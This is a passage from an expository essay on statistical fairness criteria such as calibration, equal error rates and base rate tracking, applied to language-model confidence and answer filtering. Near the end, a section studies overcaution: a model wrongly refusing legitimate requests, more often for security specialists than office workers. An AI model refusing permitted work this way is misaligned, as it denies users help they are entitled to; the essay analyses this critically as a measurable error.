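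A defender of calibration can reply that "qualified" is a verdict, not a probability. The committee could report an 84% probability for each man it approves and 27% for each woman. Those figures would be calibrated, but the committee would have to use the applicant's sex to produce them. Hedden sees the same conflict in a case where unlabeled coins are split between two rooms, and every coin lands heads 10% of the time in one room and 30% in the other. A calibrated predictor then has to use which room a coin is in. Hedden would keep calibration and drop the ban on using group membership.

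In hiring, that is hard to accept because it marks women down for the effects of past sexism. The objection is much weaker when a model is rating its own answers instead of job applicants. If a model lowers its confidence because a question is in Tamil, the lower figure reflects the model's own weakness and protects the person who asked.

### The coin case

Hedden's second argument starts with a population in which everyone is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor of whose coin will land heads uses the label as its score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the room. The table assumes that coins of each kind land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

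| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
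| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, including all those in the table, and argues:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. It violates ten of the eleven criteria and satisfies only calibration within groups.
3. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
4. Fairness therefore requires none of the ten.

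The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain the gaps. A predictor that nobody could reasonably call biased fails nearly all of the criteria, even though the criteria do not conflict here.

One might object to step 1 on the grounds that nothing can be unfair when nothing is at stake. Hedden replies that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, the result would still involve only luck. And if a criterion mattered only once someone acted on the scores, it would be more natural to call the action unfair than to call the scores unfair.

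The coin example doesn't support requiring calibration. Its scores are the coins' true chances, so they had to be calibrated, whether or not calibration is a good criterion. The reason to require it still has to come from the argument about evidence.

Hinsch (2026) shares that concern with evidence but argues, in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, that equal predictive value is the only formal test of procedural fairness. Hinsch appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, by which we should base an estimate on all the information we have. A bank knows what its model predicted about an applicant but not whether the applicant will repay. The relevant risk of error is therefore the share of mistakes among applicants with the same prediction, rather than the false positive rate, which takes the outcome as given.

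The coin case counts against this criterion, since the predictive values are 3/4 and 3/5 but nobody has been treated unfairly. By Carnap's principle, the problem is that someone who hears only the prediction "heads" no longer knows whether the label was 0.75 or 0.6. If the scores are available, the principle favours using them, which supports calibration instead of equal predictive value.

### Why clear cases produce fewer errors

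The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It is wrong 25% of the time on a coin at 0.75 and 12.5% of the time on a coin at 0.125, but 40% of the time on every coin in room B. The expected number of mistakes is therefore 12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.125 = 4 in room A and 20 × 0.4 = 8 in room B.

Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal case is one close to the threshold. On one view, equal treatment means treating marginal cases the same way in every group, so that the least suspicious person the police search is equally suspicious in each. Error rates do not measure this, because they average over everyone with the same actual outcome, including people far from the threshold. They therefore depend on how many clear cases each group contains.

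The same thing happens in the running example. The application uses one rule for both languages, accepting answers at 0.9 and discarding answers at 0.4. It is wrong about 10% of the answers it accepts and 40% of those it discards. Language A has 800 of the clearer answers, those at 0.9, and 200 at 0.4, while language B has 200 at 0.9 and 800 at 0.4. The application therefore makes 160 mistakes in A and 340 in B. Yet B has the lower false positive rate, 4% against 40%, because the application discards almost all of B's wrong answers, which sit at 0.4. More clear cases mean fewer mistakes overall, but each error rate also depends on which side of the threshold those cases fall.

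No predictor could do better than assign 0.4 to a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, because the flip is random. When a model gives an answer in Tamil a confidence of 0.4, the uncertainty usually comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and the developer may be able to reduce it with more training data in Tamil. The coin example justifies error gaps only when nobody can remove the uncertainty behind them, so a developer who has left a model with poor knowledge of one language can't excuse its errors by pointing out that its confidence is calibrated.

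### Whether coins tell us anything about people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden has shown the ten criteria to be unnecessary in general, but they deny that this is much use to data scientists. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but we can't release the same defendant many times, so a risk score has to draw on the records of similar people. Unlike the coin labels, such predictions may infringe a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so fairness might require more of them.

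They illustrate the logic with whales. Suppose whales come in two types, and someone claims that a whale must be blue to be healthy. A healthy red whale of the first type refutes the general claim. But whales of the second type might still have to be blue to be healthy, and if nearly all whales are of that type, a vet needs to know whether they do. Hertweck's (2023) short summary of the same work, *People are not coins*, adds that predictions from other people's data can be justified when they prevent greater harm, and that fairness criteria can then help keep them fair.

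Hedden's paper partly answers this. Suppose a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults from any set of features, and applicants are randomly assigned to room A or room B. Depending on who ends up in each room, the algorithm may violate every criterion except calibration, yet it treats no one unfairly because of their room. Such an algorithm can learn from other people's records, so using those records cannot by itself make the other criteria necessary.

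The variant still leaves out groups that matter. Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not shape how people behave. Random assignment also makes large gaps extremely rare. Splitting the 40 people in the coin case at random into two rooms of 20 has about a 1 in 138 billion chance of producing the exact division in the table. Hedden needs only a possible case, so this rarity does not refute the argument. But chance is not a plausible explanation for a large gap between two large groups in real data.

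The objection of Viganò and colleagues applies with full force only when an AI model scores people, for instance as borrowers or job applicants. They say the distinction carries no moral weight for things like coins, and a model's answer has no more claim to individual treatment than a coin does. The user does have such a claim, but the model's confidence is a prediction about its answer, not about the user.

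### What one counterexample proves

The coin case shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates. Unequal error rates can still matter, and Hedden claims only that the ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. Hedden also doesn't treat calibration as sufficient, since fairness may require, for example, that an algorithm ignore race and any proxies for it. A violation of one of the other criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on the mix of clear and unclear cases in each group.

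An evaluator can measure how much of a gap this mix explains by assuming that every confidence is accurate and calculating how many wrong answers the application would then accept and discard in each language. In the running example, this predicts false positive rates of 40% in A and 4% in B, which are exactly the rates observed. Miscalibration therefore explains none of the gap, and the evaluator should ask why the model is unsure so much more often in B. If the observed rates had differed from the predicted ones by more than chance allows, the confidences would have been miscalibrated.

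### Calibrated but useless

A model can pass the test of calibration within groups without its developers aiming for it. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) studied scores trained only to predict well. They proved that when the training objective is the Brier score, the average calibration gap within groups is at most 4√e, where e is the amount by which the model's Brier score exceeds that of the best possible predictor based on each case's features and group. If e is 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04. In experiments on income data and on the Broward County defendants, ordinary training came fairly close to calibration for many groups at once, even when the score did not use the group.

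Liu and colleagues conclude that we should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only if we are already comfortable with ordinary training. They also point out that a predictor can be calibrated in every group by giving each case its group's average, which they call "pathological".

The Brier score makes the defect visible, because it splits into three parts. For each level of confidence c, let n be the number of answers at that level and a the share of them that are correct. Let N be the total number of answers and b the overall accuracy. Then:

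Brier score = Σ (n/N)(c − a)² − Σ (n/N)(a − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall accuracy, and it lowers the score. The third is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew only the overall accuracy.

In the running example, the model gives half of its 2,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.4, and 65% are correct overall. Miscalibration is 0. Resolution is ½(0.9 − 0.65)² + ½(0.4 − 0.65)² = 0.0625, and uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The total is 0 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.165. The table compares this model with two equally accurate models whose confidence is less informative.

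| Confidence reported | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.4, as in the running example | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.165 |
| 0.8 for every answer in A, 0.5 for every answer in B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.205 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

All three are perfectly calibrated over the pooled answers. The last is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but testing calibration within each language reveals a failure. The middle one passes that test too, and its effects are arguably worse. An application with a threshold of 0.6 would accept every answer in A, including the 200 wrong ones, and discard every answer in B, including the 500 right ones. Speakers of B would therefore get no answers, even though the model is calibrated both overall and within each language.

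The split also explains the gap between the languages. Resolution is 0.04 in both, and the Brier scores differ (0.12 in A and 0.21 in B) only because uncertainty is 0.16 in A and 0.25 in B. Confidence therefore removes 25% of the uncertainty in A but only 16% in B.

Miscalibration is often easier to fix than confidence scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the answers a model gives in Tamil with 0.9 confidence are right 70% of the time, the developer can relabel them as 0.7 without losing information. But if the model gives every answer the same confidence, relabelling can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

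### How language models perform

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares three ways of measuring the confidence of the same model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The first is to ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. The second is to ask it whether its answer is true or false and read off the probability it gives to "True". The third, called SliCK, is to ask the question 16 times and take the share of responses that agree with the answer.

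The study used 1,500 short factual questions. Its measure of calibration, RMSCE, is the square root of the average squared gap between accuracy and mean confidence across 20 bins, so a lower score means better calibration.

| Source of the confidence | RMSCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated in words | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability given to "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 responses | 0.251 | 0.825 |

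The first two methods gave confidences close to 1 on questions that the model mostly got wrong, and they barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement among responses did much better on both measures, but it required running the model 16 times.

Calibration can improve while ranking ability gets worse, so an evaluator who checks only calibration may report an improvement and miss the decline in ranking. In a smaller test with 200 questions per task, Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences. The agreement method's calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

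Matta and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidences on related questions are consistent. For example, "In which country was the director of this film born?" combines two questions, who directed the film and where that person was born. An event that can happen only when another does cannot be the more probable of the two, so they reason that a model told the director's name should be at least as confident about the country of birth as it is about the whole question. With the agreement method, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. A calibration test would not detect this fault, because it never compares one question with another.

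The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because the director's name may contradict what the model believed. A model that wrongly attributes the film to a famous director may have high confidence in the director's birthplace, and that confidence should fall when it is given the name of someone obscure. Agreement among 16 responses is also only a rough estimate of confidence, and Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation may come from the estimate instead of the model's underlying beliefs. Either way, a developer cannot safely use these numbers as probabilities in a calculation.

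Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on overconfidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, for which they registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have stronger successors, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

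These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, in which little besides difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. Models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, which arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

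Models differed greatly in how fast their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty closely and 1 means that it hardly responds. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. LifeEval is a single, unusual task, and some models may have seen the life tables in training, so the exact figures may not carry over to other questions.

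The hard-easy effect matters for comparisons between groups. If a model finds questions harder in one language than in another, its confidence will tend to be too high in the harder language and too low in the easier one, and the two errors can offset each other in a pooled test. Du and colleagues found part of this pattern when they switched from English to Tamil and confidence fell less than accuracy did. A uniform correction would not solve the problem. In the study by Michael and colleagues, subtracting nine points from every confidence would make average confidence match accuracy, but the models would still be overconfident on the hardest questions and would become even more underconfident on the easy ones.

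## The case for equal error rates

Calibration matters most to the person reading a score, who needs to know how far to believe it, while error rates matter to the person being scored. A defendant who would not reoffend gains little from learning that most people with high scores do. They want to know how often the tool wrongly rates people who would not reoffend as high risk, and whether it makes that mistake less often in another group.

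### Two viewpoints on the same test

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrates the two viewpoints with an invented disease test, given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people: positive / negative result | 60 / 6 | 16 / 22 |
| Healthy people: positive / negative result | 20 / 14 | 5 / 57 |
| Positive results that are right | 75% | 76% |
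| Negative results that are right | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A doctor who sees a positive result can be about 75% sure that the patient is sick, whichever group the patient belongs to. But the test misses 58% of sick Blues and only 9% of sick Greens.

Hellman argues that equal predictive value is the wrong kind of measure for fairness because it bears on what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to people. If the test performs so differently for sick Greens and sick Blues, we may know what a result means without knowing whether to act on it.

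The distinction is useful but less sharp than Hellman suggests, because what we should do depends partly on what we should believe. The doctor has to know how likely the patient is to be sick before prescribing a drug with serious side effects. And when users themselves act on a model's answers, false confidence damages their decisions, as Loi and Heitz's film example showed.

Hellman's proposal concerns the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Suppose the same counts describe parole decisions, with people who would reoffend in place of the sick. The board needlessly keeps 20 Greens in prison and releases 6 who reoffend, while for Blues the figures are 5 and 22. The board seems to mind imprisoning a harmless Blue far more than imprisoning a harmless Green.

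The ratio can't prove this, because it also depends on base rates. Suppose another test misclassifies 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups. Among the Greens, 66 of whom are sick, it produces 6.8 false positives and 13.2 false negatives on average. Among the Blues, 38 of whom are sick, it produces 12.4 and 7.6. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is about 0.5 for Greens and 1.6 for Blues, although the error rates are identical. Dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate would give 1 in both groups, so an evaluator who reports an "error ratio" has to say whether it compares counts or rates.

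Hellman therefore treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Biased data can cause such a difference. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma cited drunk-driving arrests to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan doubted the statistics because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. Tests of language models can produce similarly biased data. If an automatic grader rejects correct Tamil answers because their wording differs from the answer key, the application will seem to accept more wrong answers in Tamil than it really does.

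Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, even if it has to use race or sex to interpret other information. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

### Unequal ratios as evidence of unequal care

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King hold that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group. So they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives across groups as evidence of unfairness unless something explains it away.

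In the running example, the application accepts 80 wrong answers and discards 80 correct ones in language A, a ratio of 1. In B it accepts 20 wrong answers and discards 320 correct ones, a ratio of 1/16. The application uses the same threshold in both languages, which explains the difference without any unequal weighing of errors. An evaluator who knew only the error figures might suspect instead that the developer cares less about withholding correct answers from speakers of B.

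The ratios can also be equal when the application holds A and B to different standards. To raise B's ratio to 1, the application could accept 300 of the 800 answers in B that have a confidence of 0.4. It would then accept 200 wrong answers in B and discard 200 correct ones. But it would still discard answers in A with the same confidence, and only 60% of the answers it accepted in B would be correct.

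The developer may still have cared less about B at an earlier stage and, for instance, collected less training data in that language. An evaluator won't find this by looking at the threshold, but an unequal ratio is a good reason to look for it. Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the main problems with statistical fairness criteria come from misunderstanding what they are. Auditors tend to treat a criterion as necessary for fairness, and people who train a system to satisfy one tend to treat it as sufficient.

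### What a misjudged person can complain about

Evidence of unfairness must be evidence of some wrong, and it isn't obvious what that wrong is. FIU News' *Big data and the rise of the philosopher* describes two Florida criminal cases that the philosopher Clinton Castro uses to approach the problem. Two young suspects tried to steal a bicycle and a scooter in one case, and a man stole power tools in the other. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS gave one of the young suspects, who was Black, a high-risk score and the man, who was white, a low one, but only the man went on to reoffend.

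Castro's puzzle is that such scores reproduce patterns of past discrimination yet fit the evidence well. Most of us accept many statistical judgements about people, such as an insurer's estimate that a new driver is more likely to crash, and an account of what is wrong with COMPAS should not condemn those too. Castro, writing about predictions of reoffending, tries to give equal error rates a moral foundation. On a view of this kind, the wrong lies in how errors are distributed across groups, not in statistical reasoning itself.

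Another philosopher, Sune Holm, argues that defendants who will not reoffend have equally strong claims to release, so fairness requires that they have equal chances of it. Equal false positive rates would give them those chances, at least on average across groups.

### Long's objection

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that a higher false positive rate gives nobody grounds to complain of unfairness. Long imagines a teacher marking papers from two class sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

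| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A: marked A / marked B | 18 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| Papers that deserve a B: marked A / marked B | 2 / 8 | 4 / 16 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers marked B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies with an argument in three steps:

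1. The higher false positive rate in section 2 gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been in section 1.
2. If a difference between groups gives their members no reason to prefer another group, it gives them no complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Long supports the first step by saying that Filbert's risk of error was 20%, the share of Bs that are wrong, and would have been the same in section 1. In a variation, the teacher marks section 1 more harshly, so that 3 of its 12 Bs (25%) are wrong. Long argues that Filbert should then prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate is still 40%, compared with 15% in section 1.

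But the 20% figure is a poor measure of Filbert's risk. It is the chance that a paper marked B deserved an A. Filbert knows he wrote an A paper, and he wants to know how likely such a paper was to get a B. The two sections are also less alike than they look, because 90% of the As in section 1 are right but only 60% of those in section 2.

Whether Filbert should want to switch sections depends on why the error rates differ. The A papers in section 2 may have happened to be closer to the borderline. If so, his paper would have been just as close in section 1, and moving would not have helped. Or the teacher may know that section 2 is weaker and give its doubtful papers a B. In that case the same paper would have done better in section 1, and Long's first step fails. The error rates alone don't distinguish these explanations, but the teacher could test them by re-marking the papers with the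 section names swapped.

Long also tries to explain why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each eligible person a 20% chance of missing out, so men and women miss out at the same rate. Now suppose the organisers have to guess people's heights from their stride length. A given stride is equally good evidence of height for either sex, but men are taller on average. In Long's figures, the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of 80 eligible men and 20 of 100 eligible women. They can't hold a lottery among eligible people because they don't know who is eligible. To equalise the rates using stride alone, they would need different cutoffs for men and women.

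This is a good reply to Holm if stride is the only evidence available. If the organisers could have brought a tape measure, the eligible men who stay behind have a reasonable complaint about the method. Long allows for such complaints but regards them as objections to needless inaccuracy, which do not depend on comparing error rates.

Long also argues that equalising error rates sometimes has absurd results. If a city used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising false positive rates would require a higher bar for Black defendants to receive the money, because their false positive rate is higher. A defender of equal error rates might reply that when a positive brings a benefit, the error that hurts people is the false negative. But equalising false negative rates would also favour white defendants, because COMPAS has a higher false negative rate for them. So an unequal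 error rate does not always give us a reason to change the thresholds.

Long still thinks a high false positive rate can do harm indirectly. When a community has many people in jail who did not need to be there, each further mistake may do more damage than the last. That added damage, rather than the inequality in rates itself, would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community.

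### Grant's revised criterion

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a version of equalized odds designed to survive these objections. It requires that:

- among people who are qualified, the expected share whom the procedure wrongly classes as unqualified is the same in every group; and
- among people who are unqualified, the expected share whom it wrongly classes as qualified is the same in every group.

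A person is "qualified" if they meet the standard for a given treatment, and whether they meet it is already settled when the decision is made. Only the procedure's classification of the person is left to chance. The expected shares depend on objective chances, not on what the decision-maker believes. Even a deterministic algorithm involves some chance, because its hardware may malfunction or someone may record its input data incorrectly.

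A qualification can be categorical or dispositional. A categorical qualification is a property that a person either has or lacks. If a benefit is for people below an income limit, for example, an applicant's income determines whether they qualify. A dispositional qualification depends on how likely a person is to behave in some way. Grant cites Willie Sutton, a bank robber who wrote that he loved robbing banks. Sutton was a high risk when he walked free, whether or not he later robbed another bank.

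This distinction gives Grant a reply to the coin case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The paper counts a mistake whenever a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads lands tails, so the predictor seems to have unequal error rates. But if a coin counts as qualified when its chance of heads is above 0.5, that coin is qualified however it lands. The predictor reads the labels correctly, so it classifies every coin correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. With a categorical qualification, the chances would all be 0 or 1, and nobody could construct a similar case.

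This reply makes the criterion hard to test when the qualification is a disposition. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending, and the court releases everyone whose chance is below 50%. About 30 will reoffend. ProPublica's method would count them as false negatives, but on Grant's criterion the court has made no mistakes. We observe only whether people reoffend, so we can't tell directly from the COMPAS counts whether the tool satisfies the revised criterion.

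The reply also leaves some effects of clear and unclear cases in place. If the evidence about qualified people is weaker in one group, a procedure will misjudge more of that group's qualified people even when it treats all evidence alike. Grant thinks this can itself be unfair and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the problem "evidentiary unfairness". People from poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan have trouble showing it, because lenders take the neighbourhood as a sign of risk. Grant's explanation is persuasive where past disadvantage has shaped the evidence, but it does not apply if one group has more borderline cases purely by luck.

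Another objection, which Hinsch pressed in defending predictive value, is that fairness can't depend on the truth because the decision-maker doesn't know it when deciding. Grant accepts that we can't always tell whether a procedure is fair. People's duty to gather evidence before they act makes this less strange, since that duty is hard to explain if only their present beliefs matter. A judge who could easily learn more about a defendant should do so, even if the decision already fits the evidence on file.

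The objection has less force for AI models, because the evaluator often knows the truth. A test set comes with an answer key, and each answer is either correct or incorrect. The application still has to decide without the key, but the evaluator can measure its error rates afterwards, and the developer can use those rates to improve it.

### Equality by making things worse

The easiest way to equalise error rates is usually to give the better-served group worse results. In the running example, the application could raise A's false negative rate to B's 64% by accepting only 40% of the answers in A that have a confidence of 0.9. Speakers of A would lose 432 correct answers and avoid 48 wrong ones, while speakers of B would gain nothing.

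Equalising both error rates changes the results in both languages. One way to do this is to accept a random 53% of the answers at 0.9 in A, and all of the answers at 0.9 plus a random 18% of those at 0.4 in B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 720 | 379 | 180 | 237 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 42 | 20 | 105 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 21% | 4% | 21% |
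| False negative rate | 10% | 53% | 64% | 53% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

Speakers of B get 57 more correct answers but also 85 more wrong ones, and speakers of A lose nearly half of their correct answers. It seems unlikely that either group would ask for this for the sake of fairness.

Other fairness criteria can have similar effects. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) simulates college admissions and finds that several popular criteria would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise admit. One would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

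A defender of equal error rates can reply that a gap may be unfair even if some ways of closing it are worse. That is a fair point, but it means a developer can't decide what to do from the criterion alone. The developer also needs a rule against harming one group without helping another, and under that rule improving the model in B would be better than either adjustment above.

### Accepting a model's wrong answers

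The false positive rate is a poor guide to fairness when an application chooses which answers to show. It is ten times as high in A as in B, yet speakers of A see 720 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, while speakers of B see 180 and 20. We apply Long's test by asking whether speakers of A have any reason to want B's service. If they switched, they would avoid 60 wrong answers but lose 540 correct ones, so they would benefit only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

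A false positive about a defendant wrongs that person, but here the thing misclassified is a wrong answer, which has no claim to be rejected. Users care how many wrong answers they see, not what share of the model's wrong answers those are. The false negative rate is more informative. When the model's answer is correct, speakers of B are far more likely than speakers of A to receive nothing, which is a real reason to prefer the other service.

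### Refusing legitimate requests

When a model refuses a request because it might be harmful, the sender is in much the same position as the defendant. Here a positive is a harmful request, and a false positive is a legitimate request that the model refuses. Suppose a company offers the same model through two tools, one for computer security specialists and one for office workers, and each tool receives 1,000 requests.

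| | Security tool | Office tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused / answered | 80 / 20 | 16 / 4 |
| Legitimate requests: refused / answered | 80 / 820 | 16 / 964 |
| Refusals that are justified | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful requests answered | 20% | 20% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 8.9% | 1.6% |

A specialist with a legitimate request is more than five times as likely to be wrongly refused as an office worker with a legitimate request. The company could point out that the tools have equal predictive value, meaning that a refusal is equally likely to be justified in either one. That doesn't answer the specialist's complaint, because the specialist already knows that refusing this request would be a mistake.

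The evaluator can find out what causes the gap by sending the same legitimate requests through both tools. If the model refuses more of them in the security tool, it is refusing some requests because of where they come from. The specialist then has a reason to prefer the office tool, and Long's argument does not apply. If the refusal rates are the same, the gap comes from what specialists ask. Their legitimate questions about malware look more like harmful ones, so the model needs better ways to tell them apart, such as information about a verified user's job. Refusing another 71 legitimate office requests would also close the gap, without helping anyone.

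The comparison needs enough requests to distinguish a real gap from chance. At the refusal rates in the table, an evaluator who sent 200 identical requests through each tool would expect about 18 refusals from one and 3 from the other. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The same test could not reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 3% from one of 2%.

Grant's distinction affects how the evaluator labels these requests. A request for working instructions to make a nerve agent is harmful whoever sends it, so its label is categorical. Whether it is safe to explain how a particular computer worm spreads may depend on what the sender is likely to do with the explanation, which would make the label dispositional. The evaluator can only estimate that likelihood. If the evaluator assumes the worst about one group of users, the test will count wrongful refusals of that group as correct,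 and the measured error rates will make the model look fairer than it is.

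## Other criteria: tracking real differences and closing gaps in accuracy

Several philosophers see merit in both calibration and equal error rates and have looked for a criterion that keeps part of each. Their proposals weaken calibration or change which cases an evaluator compares. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone instead ask whether a model could serve a disadvantaged group better than it does. That question is more useful for judging a model's answers, because a developer can make the answers more accurate.

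### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking in 2022. It requires the difference between any two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva holds that equally risky groups should not get different average scores and that groups that differ in risk should not get the same one.

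To see what the criterion can detect, suppose a bank scores the default risk of 1,000 borrowers in each of two towns.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers scored 0.10 / 0.50 | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 |
| Defaults at 0.10 / 0.50 | 45 / 10 | 5 / 90 |
| Default rate | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Average score | 0.14 | 0.46 |

In both towns, 5% of borrowers with a score of 0.10 default, as do 10% of those with a score of 0.50, so the score passes the weak form of calibration that COMPAS roughly satisfies. Yet it makes South look 32 points riskier than North when the real difference is 4 points. If the bank set interest rates by these scores, borrowers in South would pay for defaults that never happen. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, which applies Eva's criterion to the courtroom tool, attributes to Eva the view that weak calibration is not enough for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary.

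Full calibration would also rule out the bank's scores, since half of the borrowers at 0.50 would have to default. Base rate tracking is less strict because it compares only averages, so some bad scores satisfy it. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, give an example with one positive and one negative case in each of two groups. In one group the positive case gets a score of 3/4 and the negative case 2/3, and in the other group these scores are reversed. Both groups have the same average score and the same base rate, so the scores satisfy the criterion, even though the second group's negative case scores higher than its positive case.

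A model that exaggerates uniformly also passes. If its average confidence is 90% in a language where it is right 80% of the time, and 60% in a language where it is right 50% of the time, it overstates its accuracy by ten points in both. Eva also considered a version that compares ratios, which this model would fail because 90/80 is less than 60/50. Ratios are more informative when positives are rare. A detector that reports a 1% risk of misconduct in two deployments, when the true rates are 1% and 0.1%, is off by less than a point under the original version but by a factor of ten under the ratio version.

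The ratio version has its own defect, which Stewart (2024) shows in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* by considering what each criterion would require if it held for every possible group. A detector that gave every case a score of zero would satisfy the ratio version for every group, however much misconduct it missed. The original version would require perfect prediction, because a single positive case and a single negative case would each count as a group. Their base rates are 1 and 0, so their scores must also differ by 1, which is possible only if the positive case scores 1 and the negative case scores 0.

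Hedden's coin case does not count against base rate tracking, because the average label in each room is 0.5 and half of the coins in each room land heads. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Eva's intuition that groups with different risks should get different scores, using the example of airport security. Everyone puts their bags through the scanner, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items. Extra checks for riskier passengers can seem unfair. This is a good objection to acting on every difference in risk, but a weaker one to the scores themselves, because airport staff can scan everyone without believing that everyone is equally risky.

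David Gray Grant's point about unequal evidence suggests a more serious problem. If a lender estimated every applicant's risk as the default rate of their neighbourhood, its estimates would track base rates exactly. Yet a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood would have a complaint that no comparison of averages could reveal.

### The conflict with equal error rates

Weakening calibration to base rate tracking does not remove the conflict with error-rate balance. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that a score can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. They state error-rate balance in terms of average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Let μ be a group's base rate, F the average score of its negatives, and M one minus the average score of its positives. Then in every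 group:

average score − μ = F − μ(F + M)

Base rate tracking makes the left side the same in every group, and error-rate balance does the same for F and M. So μ(F + M) must also be the same in every group. This requires either that the base rates are equal or that F + M is zero, in which case every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. Stewart and colleagues show that the ratio version leads to the same result.

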